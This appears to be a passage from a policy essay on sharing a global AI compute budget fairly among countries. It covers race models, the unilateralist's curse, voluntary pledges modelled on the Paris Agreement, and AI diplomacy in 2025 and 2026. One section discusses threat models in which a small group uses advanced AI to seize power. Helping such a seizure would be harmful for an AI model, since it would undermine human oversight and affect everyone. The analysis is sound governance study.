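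Sandel's point about sacrifice also depends on how strict the cap is. Under the example budget, the United States could buy back its present share for about $600 million a year at the price of chip time, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4's training run cost. That is a small sum for the richest country in the world, but its 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be three-quarters of a total much smaller than today's, and American companies would have to leave most of their chips idle.

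## Whether equal distribution makes catastrophe more likely

If a treaty moved part of a fixed total of compute from a few American companies to developers in a hundred other countries, the chance of catastrophe could rise or fall, whereas the way governments divide a carbon budget doesn't change how much the planet warms.

How the budget is divided could affect the size of each training run, how careful developers are and whether they race one another. Equal shares could therefore be fair but unsafe. Nigerians would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, so a fair division that made one more likely could leave them worse off.

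A treaty could give countries equal chips for ordinary uses, equal income from permits, or equal rights to train frontier models. Equal chips for ordinary uses would add little danger. The 210 H100s that could serve Nigeria's clinics would need about 150 years at half speed to perform a training run the size of Grok 4's. They could pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months, so a strict treaty would still have to inspect them. Equal income adds little danger either, as long as the cap limits how much compute the money can buy. The objection therefore applies mainly to frontier training. (The arithmetic in this section is our own unless a source is named.)

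### More teams in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

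A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters. If *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution can make up for the widest possible gap in skill. If *µ* is 6, it can make up for only a sixth of that gap.

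Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

When *e* and *µ* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team in a crowded race has less reason to be careful, because cutting corners endangers a victory it probably wouldn't have had.

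The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5, which we calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 6, two teams | *µ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot to winning. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

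The model assumes that every team has the same chance of being strong, but a legal right to train would not make Nigeria a contender, so counting the 193 members of the UN as 193 teams would exaggerate the danger. The bottom row of the table suggests a better version of the objection. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, while one that is 0.1 ahead has a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The United States now has a huge lead in compute, but under equal shares India and China would be almost level, so neither would be far enough ahead to take many precautions, even if only a few countries trained large models.

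The model by Armstrong and his co-authors does not include a treaty, however. Its teams can cut safety as far as they like, whereas a government that meters computation can also make developers test their systems before release.

### Models with a fixed pool, and models of stopping

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the recent model closest to an aggregate budget. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each divides its resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

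This supports the objection to equal training rights more directly than the 2013 model does, because the total stays constant and only its division changes. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters by entering the race. The effect of a new entrant therefore depends on how it behaves as well as how many rivals it has.

The number of teams also matters in *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race where some teams never take precautions. A larger group is more likely to include at least one such team, which then wins, so regulators have to step in under a wider range of conditions.

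In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when rivals stop racing. Two firms advance until each chooses to stop for good, and a disaster would end the profits of both. Continuing a little longer raises a firm's profits by some percentage but carries some chance of losing everything. Once the chance of disaster exceeds the percentage gain, a firm prefers to stop if its rival also stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. They note that this argument also works for more than two firms.

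If firms find out only after a long delay that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. It becomes the only outcome if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational. This suggests that a treaty could tolerate more developers if it had good inspectors. But inspectors would also reveal how capable each developer is, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes racers less careful. Inspectors might therefore do best to report quickly who has stopped but keep details of capability confidential.

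Theorists disagree about whether fear of disaster restrains a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A low hazard sustains racing, a high one rules it out, and at levels in between both racing and restraint are stable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a higher risk does not deter the players. That model also has only two players, though the paper acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part in the real race. Negotiators can therefore learn much more from these newer models about the United States and China than about a world in which dozens of governments may train large models.

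### The unilateralist's curse

Spreading the right to train AI models could be dangerous even if nobody raced. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays. Even if all twenty want what is best for everyone, the most optimistic one decides the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include one that is far too optimistic.

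If each of *N* governments has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful training run to be worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of five governments independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful run, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. The usual remedy is a vote. In the table, each government also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial run.

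| Who decides | Chance that a harmful run goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial run does not |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can start it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Five governments that can each act separately are about four times as likely as one government to permit a harmful run, but if the five decide by vote, they are only about a tenth as likely as one government to permit it. Equality between countries therefore raises or lowers the risk depending on whether it gives them separate rights to act or a joint decision. If a run could cause an irreversible catastrophe, requiring four-fifths of governments to approve it is easy to defend, since mistakenly rejecting a good run usually only delays it.

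These figures hold only if the governments' errors are independent. If all five governments relied on the same faulty safety test, the chance of a harmful run would be 10 percent under every rule. The curse also applies only to governments able to act, so Estonia's judgement about a run of Grok 4's size would not matter unless Estonia sold or pooled its share.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes a concession in the 2016 paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have helped correct for that. I would add that the historical record contains only mistakes that the world survived.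 The rabbits that a landowner released in Australia in 1859 overran large areas of farmland, but people survived to record the mistake.

New entrants might also be more likely to err. A government with no experienced inspectors would have trouble judging its own laboratory's claims, and every laboratory that holds a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal it. But Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had enough security to be likely to stop a cybercrime syndicate or a dishonest employee, and the most serious AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 involved systems from a few leading developers. Those incidents are weak evidence that newcomers would do better, since hardly any have systems powerful enough to cause them, but they are a reason not to assume that the present leaders are safe.

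### The dangers of concentration

Reducing the number of developers increases another risk, that of a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom could refuse. Someone who controlled AI systems able to do their work would need far fewer accomplices, and the plot would be hard to detect or resist if nobody else had comparable systems.

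Forethought's *AGI and World Government* extends the worry from one country to the world. If AI improved itself very quickly, the first project to reach AGI could determine what happened next, sharing its power only if it chose to. The argument is strongest if progress is fast and concentrated, but equal shares of next year's budget would also be worth least in that case.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes the overall effect of merging the Western projects as very unclear, but Forethought tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. The paper also lists less access to advanced AI for the rest of the world among the downsides, and warns that a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks. The essay *ai centralization and the one ring* suggests that having several projects could remove much of the concern about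 power, but concedes that decentralised developers find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

These arguments support having a few independent projects much better than they support equal training rights. Four developers instead of one would give the world rivals that can expose and resist a seizure of power. Going from four to forty adds much less protection, while the chance that one of them misjudges a harmful run keeps growing. But all four projects could be American, which would give a Nigerian little more protection from the United States than a single project would.

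Excluded states might also cheat or race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, and a country could easily see a treaty that reserved frontier training for others as a way for them to win the race by law. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development, which is more worrying because the states most tempted to race in secret would be the ones furthest behind. Most excluded states could not get far, because a frontier run takes a huge number of chips, and Nigeria, for example, could not hide a data centre that big. The danger comes mainly from excluded countries that are rich, can buy chips or have a powerful ally. A negotiator who cared only about cheating would therefore make concessions to the Gulf states and ignore Nigeria, so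 Nigeria's claim to equal treatment has to rest on fairness.

### Small shares and large runs

Equal shares might reduce the danger because they are small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the chance of disaster depends only on how far the leader has advanced, so adding weaker developers does not raise it. Under the example budget, India could make the largest training run with one year's equal share, about a quarter the size of the run the United States could make if shares followed present use.

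Suppose that risk rises with the square of a run's compute, and that one run using the whole budget would impose a risk of 1 percent. If the United States, China, India, the European Union and Nigeria each put their whole share into one run, their combined risk would be about 0.57 percent if shares followed present use and about 0.07 percent if shares were equal. Including other countries would change either figure only slightly. Equal division would then cut the risk by a factor of about eight, provided that laboratories did not become more careless. If risk instead rises less than proportionally with compute, equal division would increase it.

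Equal shares that are too small for dangerous training wouldn't prevent it for long unless the total budget shrank. Better algorithms would soon make up for the smaller shares, and countries could pool, save or trade compute until they had enough for a large run. Someone who favours equal shares for this protection should support a low limit on the compute used in any single training run, which restricts dangerous training directly and doesn't depend on a country's population.

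### Entitlement without exercise

Equal ownership of the budget does not require equal use. Each country could own a share in proportion to its population, while only a few licensed projects carried out frontier training. Those projects would lease allowances from countries each year, and any country could refuse to renew.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections, but keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and negotiate disarmament, and other signatories have complained for decades about how little disarmament followed. Belfield proposes an AI version, in which an international agency would check how each state regulates frontier AI and have a duty to promote access and benefit-sharing. Only states that met its standards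 could import the most advanced chips.

For this to be fair, licences have to depend on a laboratory's precautions, not its nationality. American companies would have to apply like anyone else, and the agency could not refuse a Nigerian laboratory that met the standard just because existing licensees disliked competition. The agency could still limit the number of licences, but it would need a rule for choosing among qualified applicants.

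Countries that agreed not to use their shares would have a claim to help decide which runs go ahead. Plan A does little to meet that claim. In its story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while in use, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain until both countries agree to a ban. More generally, the world in the scenario bans practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. A critic objected that this lets the stronger party win each dispute, and doubted that China would accept giving votes to other democracies, which might outnumber it. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan was still significantly better than the present situation and that it would welcome a better structure.

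A vote restricted to countries able to train would be biased towards approval. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents are unable to act because they judged the project unwise and never developed the means to carry it out. Excluding them leaves only voters who were already in favour. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that it may be unfair for a nation to influence others through a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result. On that reasoning, the United States should not expect a vote on other countries' training runs unless it would accept losing a vote on its own.

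Excluded countries would also have a claim to income. Sharing income between the leading powers could reduce their motive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A winner that raced has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a winner that paused always avoids it. A safe win is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. In one case, the countries are evenly matched, a catastrophe is worth nothing to either, and racing against a paused rival gives a 75 percent chance of winning. Then, whatever the other does, each country does better to pause if *W* is below about 0.18 and better to race if *W* is above 0.45. In between, each does best to copy the other.

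A treaty that improved the loser's position would lower *W* and could move the two countries out of the range where both race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this kind of profit-sharing using the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors. With five teams, no information and *µ* at 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. But income sharing can't remove every motive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into parts due to impatience, the hazard that falls on others, and the contest itself, and sharing the prize mainly affects the contest.

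Nigeria cannot win the AI race, so paying it would not slow the race, and the case for payment has to rest on what Nigerians own and the risk they bear. At $3 per H100-hour, Nigeria's equal share of the example budget would rent for about $25 million a year. If the licensed projects had a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths in Nigeria would be 235,000 a year. The rent would come to about $107 per expected death, which few people would call adequate compensation. A strict cap would raise the price, but the price would still be based on the value of computation rather than the value of the lives at risk.

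Rent could also distort the vote. If countries earned money only when a run went ahead, they would have a reason to approve runs they thought dangerous. Because they would all have the same incentive, a majority vote would no longer cancel out their errors. A treaty could avoid this by fixing each country's income several years in advance and paying it whether or not the next run took place.

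## Allocation formulas and voluntary national pledges

Every scheme described so far requires governments to agree on a world total and a rule for dividing it, which they have never done for greenhouse gases. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country instead sets its own target and governments compare the results publicly, an arrangement called pledge and review. Almost any government can join such a system, whereas governments that lost under a formula could refuse to take part. But unlike shares set by a formula, the pledges need not add up to the limit.

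### From Kyoto to Paris

Under the UN climate convention of 1992, countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase the negotiators left undefined. In 1995 governments decided that the first binding targets would cover only industrialised countries, and several then proposed formulas. Norway wanted to combine emissions per person, emissions per unit of output and income per person. Brazil wanted each country's cut to reflect how much its past emissions had warmed the planet.

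The governments that met in Kyoto in 1997 adopted none of these and instead negotiated a target for each country. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent from 1990 levels, the United States 7 percent and Japan 6 percent, while Australia, which refused to agree until the end, obtained an increase of 8 percent. The same negotiations gave Russia and Ukraine their surplus quotas. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent. But governments also negotiated the next period's targets, and a country could avoid the penalty by declining to take one.

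In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that covered all the large emitters. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord with two blank appendices, where countries could enter their own targets. A few governments objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. Countries responsible for most of the world's emissions still submitted targets within months.

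The Paris Agreement turned this practice into a treaty. Each country must submit a target every five years, and each new target should go beyond the last. A "global stocktake", also held every five years, compares collective progress with the temperature goals. The treaty obliges a country to have a target and to take measures towards it, but not to reach it, and its compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Late in the talks, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the provision that rich countries set economy-wide targets. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

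Allocation formulas failed in the climate talks partly because officials can calculate what a formula would give their country before agreeing to it. The talks work by consensus because governments have never agreed on voting rules, so a few countries that would lose under a formula can block it even if most support it. Many developing countries feared that a universal formula would cap their growth, while the United States would not accept one that exempted them.

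The European Union uses a formula among its members. National 2030 targets for emissions from transport, buildings, farming and small industry range from a 10 percent cut in Bulgaria to 50 percent in Germany and four other rich countries, mostly according to income per person. But EU members can outvote a government that objects, a court can enforce the result, and the EU budget supports poorer members. A new compute treaty would have no comparable voting rule, court or budget.

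### How far the pledges fall short

Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts the world needs. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the world emitted about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. Emissions would have to fall 45 percent by 2035 to keep the overshoot of 1.5 °C as small as possible. If countries carried out their latest pledges in full, emissions would fall 11 to 15 percent, a quarter to a third of the necessary cut.

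Those pledges, if followed by similar efforts, imply 2.6 °C of warming this century, and current policies imply 2.8 °C. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries met their pledges. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the worse outlook to the formal US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

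Reviewers can also make a shortfall look smaller by changing the benchmark. UNEP, whose text appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes. The gap would be 25 billion against the pathway UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. UNEP had good reason to change the pathway, since cuts can no longer begin in 2020, but the gap no longer reflects five years of delay. The gap between countries' pledges and their policies also narrowed, largely because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge.

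Only 60 of 193 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. About two-thirds of countries had done so by the time of the 2026 report.

The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Talks ran almost 50 hours over, mainly because of a dispute about whether the text should mention the transition away from fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. The EU said the draft risked backtracking on earlier commitments (Down To Earth, *COP31 ends with no major deal*).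 Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what features national pledges should have, and postponed the issue to the next conference.

### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice found in a unanimous advisory opinion that countries cannot pledge whatever they like on climate, although many governments had assumed they could. Each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court also said that a state that breaches its duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and, in some cases, pay compensation.

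However, each government writes only its own pledge and cannot tell from the total how much of the shortfall it is responsible for. The court named past emissions, level of development and national circumstances as relevant but gave no formula for combining them, so holding a particular government responsible still requires one.

### Formulas as yardsticks

In a 2017 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Robiou du Pont and colleagues took emissions pathways that met the Paris goals and divided them among countries by five rules. Two were versions of equal shares per person, one of which also counted past emissions. The others were ability to pay, Greenhouse Development Rights, and each country's present share of emissions. China's pledge fell short of all five rules. The American and Indian pledges each met two, and the EU's met three, so all three governments could call their pledges fair by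 at least one published rule.

In 2018 Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen found that countries' pledges for 2030 added up to about what the world would emit if every country chose the allocation rule that was least strict for it. They calculated that if all countries matched the ambition of India's pledge, the planet would warm by 2.6 °C. The figure was 3.2 °C for the EU's pledge, 4 °C for the United States' and more than 5.1 °C for China's. They suggested letting each country keep its preferred rule but apply it to a stricter warming goal. If every country aimed for 1.1 °C in this way, the world might limit warming to 1.5 °C.

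The same thing would happen with the example budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If the United States claimed its present share of compute and everyone else claimed equal shares per person, the claims would add up to 171 percent of the budget. To stay within it, every country would have to apply its favourite rule to a budget of about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (The arithmetic for AI in this section is our own.)

The next table compares three invented pledges with four rules. Each figure is the pledge divided by the share the rule would allow, so a figure above 1 means the pledge exceeds that share. The contraction and convergence column uses the midpoint of a ten-year linear path. The last column uses the original responsibility-capacity index and assumes the budget is half of what the world would otherwise use.

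| Pledged yearly limit | Present shares | Equal shares per person | Contraction and convergence | Greenhouse Development Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.7 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| China, 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| India, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Each government could cite two rules in its favour. The two that approve of the American pledge are the two that condemn the others.

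Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates about 40 countries, collects the published estimates of each country's fair share, from the most lenient to the strictest. It then calculates how close to the strict end of its range every country would have to be for the world to meet a given temperature limit, and rates each pledge against that common position. This stops countries from all taking the lenient end, but the ratings depend on which studies are included.

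Reviewers could also exclude some rules. Lavanya Rajamani and colleagues argued in 2021 that grandfathering has no basis in international environmental law. Without grandfathering, the first column of the table, only Greenhouse Development Rights would support the American pledge, and its baseline favours the United States.

An allocation formula has the most force when a domestic court adopts it as a benchmark. Germany's advisory council on the environment divided a global carbon budget by population, which gave Germany 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. In 2021 the Constitutional Court used this figure to show that the climate law would leave less than a billion tonnes for the years after 2030, and told the legislature to revise the law. Germany then raised its 2030 target from a 55 percent emissions cut to 65 percent.

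### Pledges in the laboratory

In a 2012 experiment, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether the fear of a disaster would make people cooperate. Students played in groups of ten for real money. Each could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

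Most groups reached the target. If the other nine players each give 15 chips, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by also giving 15, which costs €6. Making the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, didn't undermine cooperation.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold for avoiding disaster could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. With the 5-cent payment, the player gains 20 cents from a chip that costs €1, although the group gains €2. So nobody contributes the expensive chips. The pool can then hold at most 100 chips, and disaster is practically certain even if players contribute all their cheap chips.

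A follow-up in 2014 varied the width of the range and found that cooperation often recovered when it was narrow. With the payoffs above, a player has reason to keep buying expensive chips only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, roughly a tenth of the target. In a 2016 experiment on pledge and review, Barrett and Dannenberg let players judge one another's behaviour. Review led groups to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had little effect on how much they gave.

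Nobody knows to within 10 percent how much compute makes a training run dangerous, and proposed bans start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This uncertainty suggests that fear of crossing the threshold would not be enough to make governments keep their pledges.

The games had ten equal players, though, while AI has two main ones. If two players each held five of the ten positions, a further chip in the uncertain range would be worth €1 to its giver, exactly what it cost, so full cooperation could barely be sustained. Governments can also inspect one another and retaliate, which students in a single session could not do.

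### When one run breaks the limit

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some shared benefits depend on everyone's total effort and others on the weakest contribution. He illustrated the second kind with an island whose residents each build part of a sea wall. The lowest section determines whether the island floods.

Cutting emissions depends on total effort. If ten countries each promise to cut 10 tonnes and one does nothing, the world still gets 90 percent of the cut. A ceiling on the size of training runs, however, works only if every country complies. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP, nine countries train nothing, and the tenth trains a model with 10²⁶. The average is exactly at the ceiling, but if runs above it are dangerous, the limit has failed completely. Adding up AI pledges, as UNEP does with climate pledges, would not reveal this failure.

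The review would also have to be much faster than the Paris Agreement's five-yearly stocktake. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 100 days, so seventeen such runs could follow one another between two stocktakes. A country can make up for some excess carbon emissions later, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once someone has stolen or published it, so inspectors would need notice before a run began.

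An aggregate budget suits voluntary pledges better, because each country that misses its pledge adds a limited amount to the total. But this holds only if the risk depends on total compute rather than the size of the largest run, and much of the concern about AI is about the largest runs.

If 193 countries each had a 99 percent chance of keeping their promise, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 14 percent. If only five countries could perform a dangerous run, it would be 95 percent. The concentration of compute, which makes equal sharing hard to negotiate, therefore makes pledges more workable. By the figures used here, the United States and China have about 80 percent of the world's AI compute, but together they emit well under half of its greenhouse gases.

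Pledges are also easy to start. Two governments could each announce a ceiling without agreeing on fair shares, baselines or population figures, and each could make its pledge conditional on the other's. Many developing countries made part of their Paris pledges conditional on finance. The two governments would, however, have to pledge in the same unit. Under the Paris Agreement, some countries promised absolute emissions cuts and others promised lower emissions per unit of output, which makes the pledges hard to compare. AI pledges would be just as hard to compare if one country limited the size of training runs and the other promised to register its chips.

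A pact between the United States and China would not hold for long without other countries. If American and Chinese compute stayed constant while everyone else's grew 2.2-fold a year, the rest of the world would match today's global total in about two years, provided it could buy the chips. The Paris Agreement took effect once at least 55 countries with 55 percent of emissions had joined. An AI treaty that required 55 percent of compute could never take effect without the United States, which would meet that threshold by itself.

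### AI diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

No government has yet pledged a limit on compute in an international agreement. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The New Delhi Declaration, from India's AI summit in February 2026, is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. These initiatives give governments places to talk and a common vocabulary. The scientific panel could eventually review national targets for AI, as UNEP does for emissions, but there are no targets to review yet.

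In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added to calls for limits with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Later that month, six technology companies and President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord sets no limit on compute, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement on self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

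Trump has rejected international limits on AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk".

The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, launched at COP31, is the closest AI equivalent to the Paris model, though it covers AI's environmental footprint rather than catastrophic risk. Signatories choose from a menu of voluntary commitments, such as asking AI providers to disclose their energy use. The pledge also invites them to take stock together at each UN climate conference until 2030. One option is to support "equitable access to computing capacity" in developing countries, but the pledge does not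 specify how much support.

According to Discover's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026), the pledge's first signatories included eleven governments, among them Germany, Brazil, South Korea and Uganda. The United States and China were not among the first signatories, and Alibaba was the only big technology company on the list. A World Resources Institute official praised the pledge's direction but said it had no way to hold signatories to account. Its easy terms did not attract the countries with most of the compute, which weakens the claim that such terms are enough to bring them in.

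The United States and China prefer to deal with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

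Before the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC after the meeting that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Like early climate pledges, neither promise names a quantity anyone could check. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because two governments that measure danger differently cannot review each other's limits.

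The only strict limits on compute between the United States and China are American export controls. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the US Commerce Department tightened these controls days before the summit to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The controls restrict China's compute without any formula or pledge of American restraint in return. Beijing has threatened countermeasures, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
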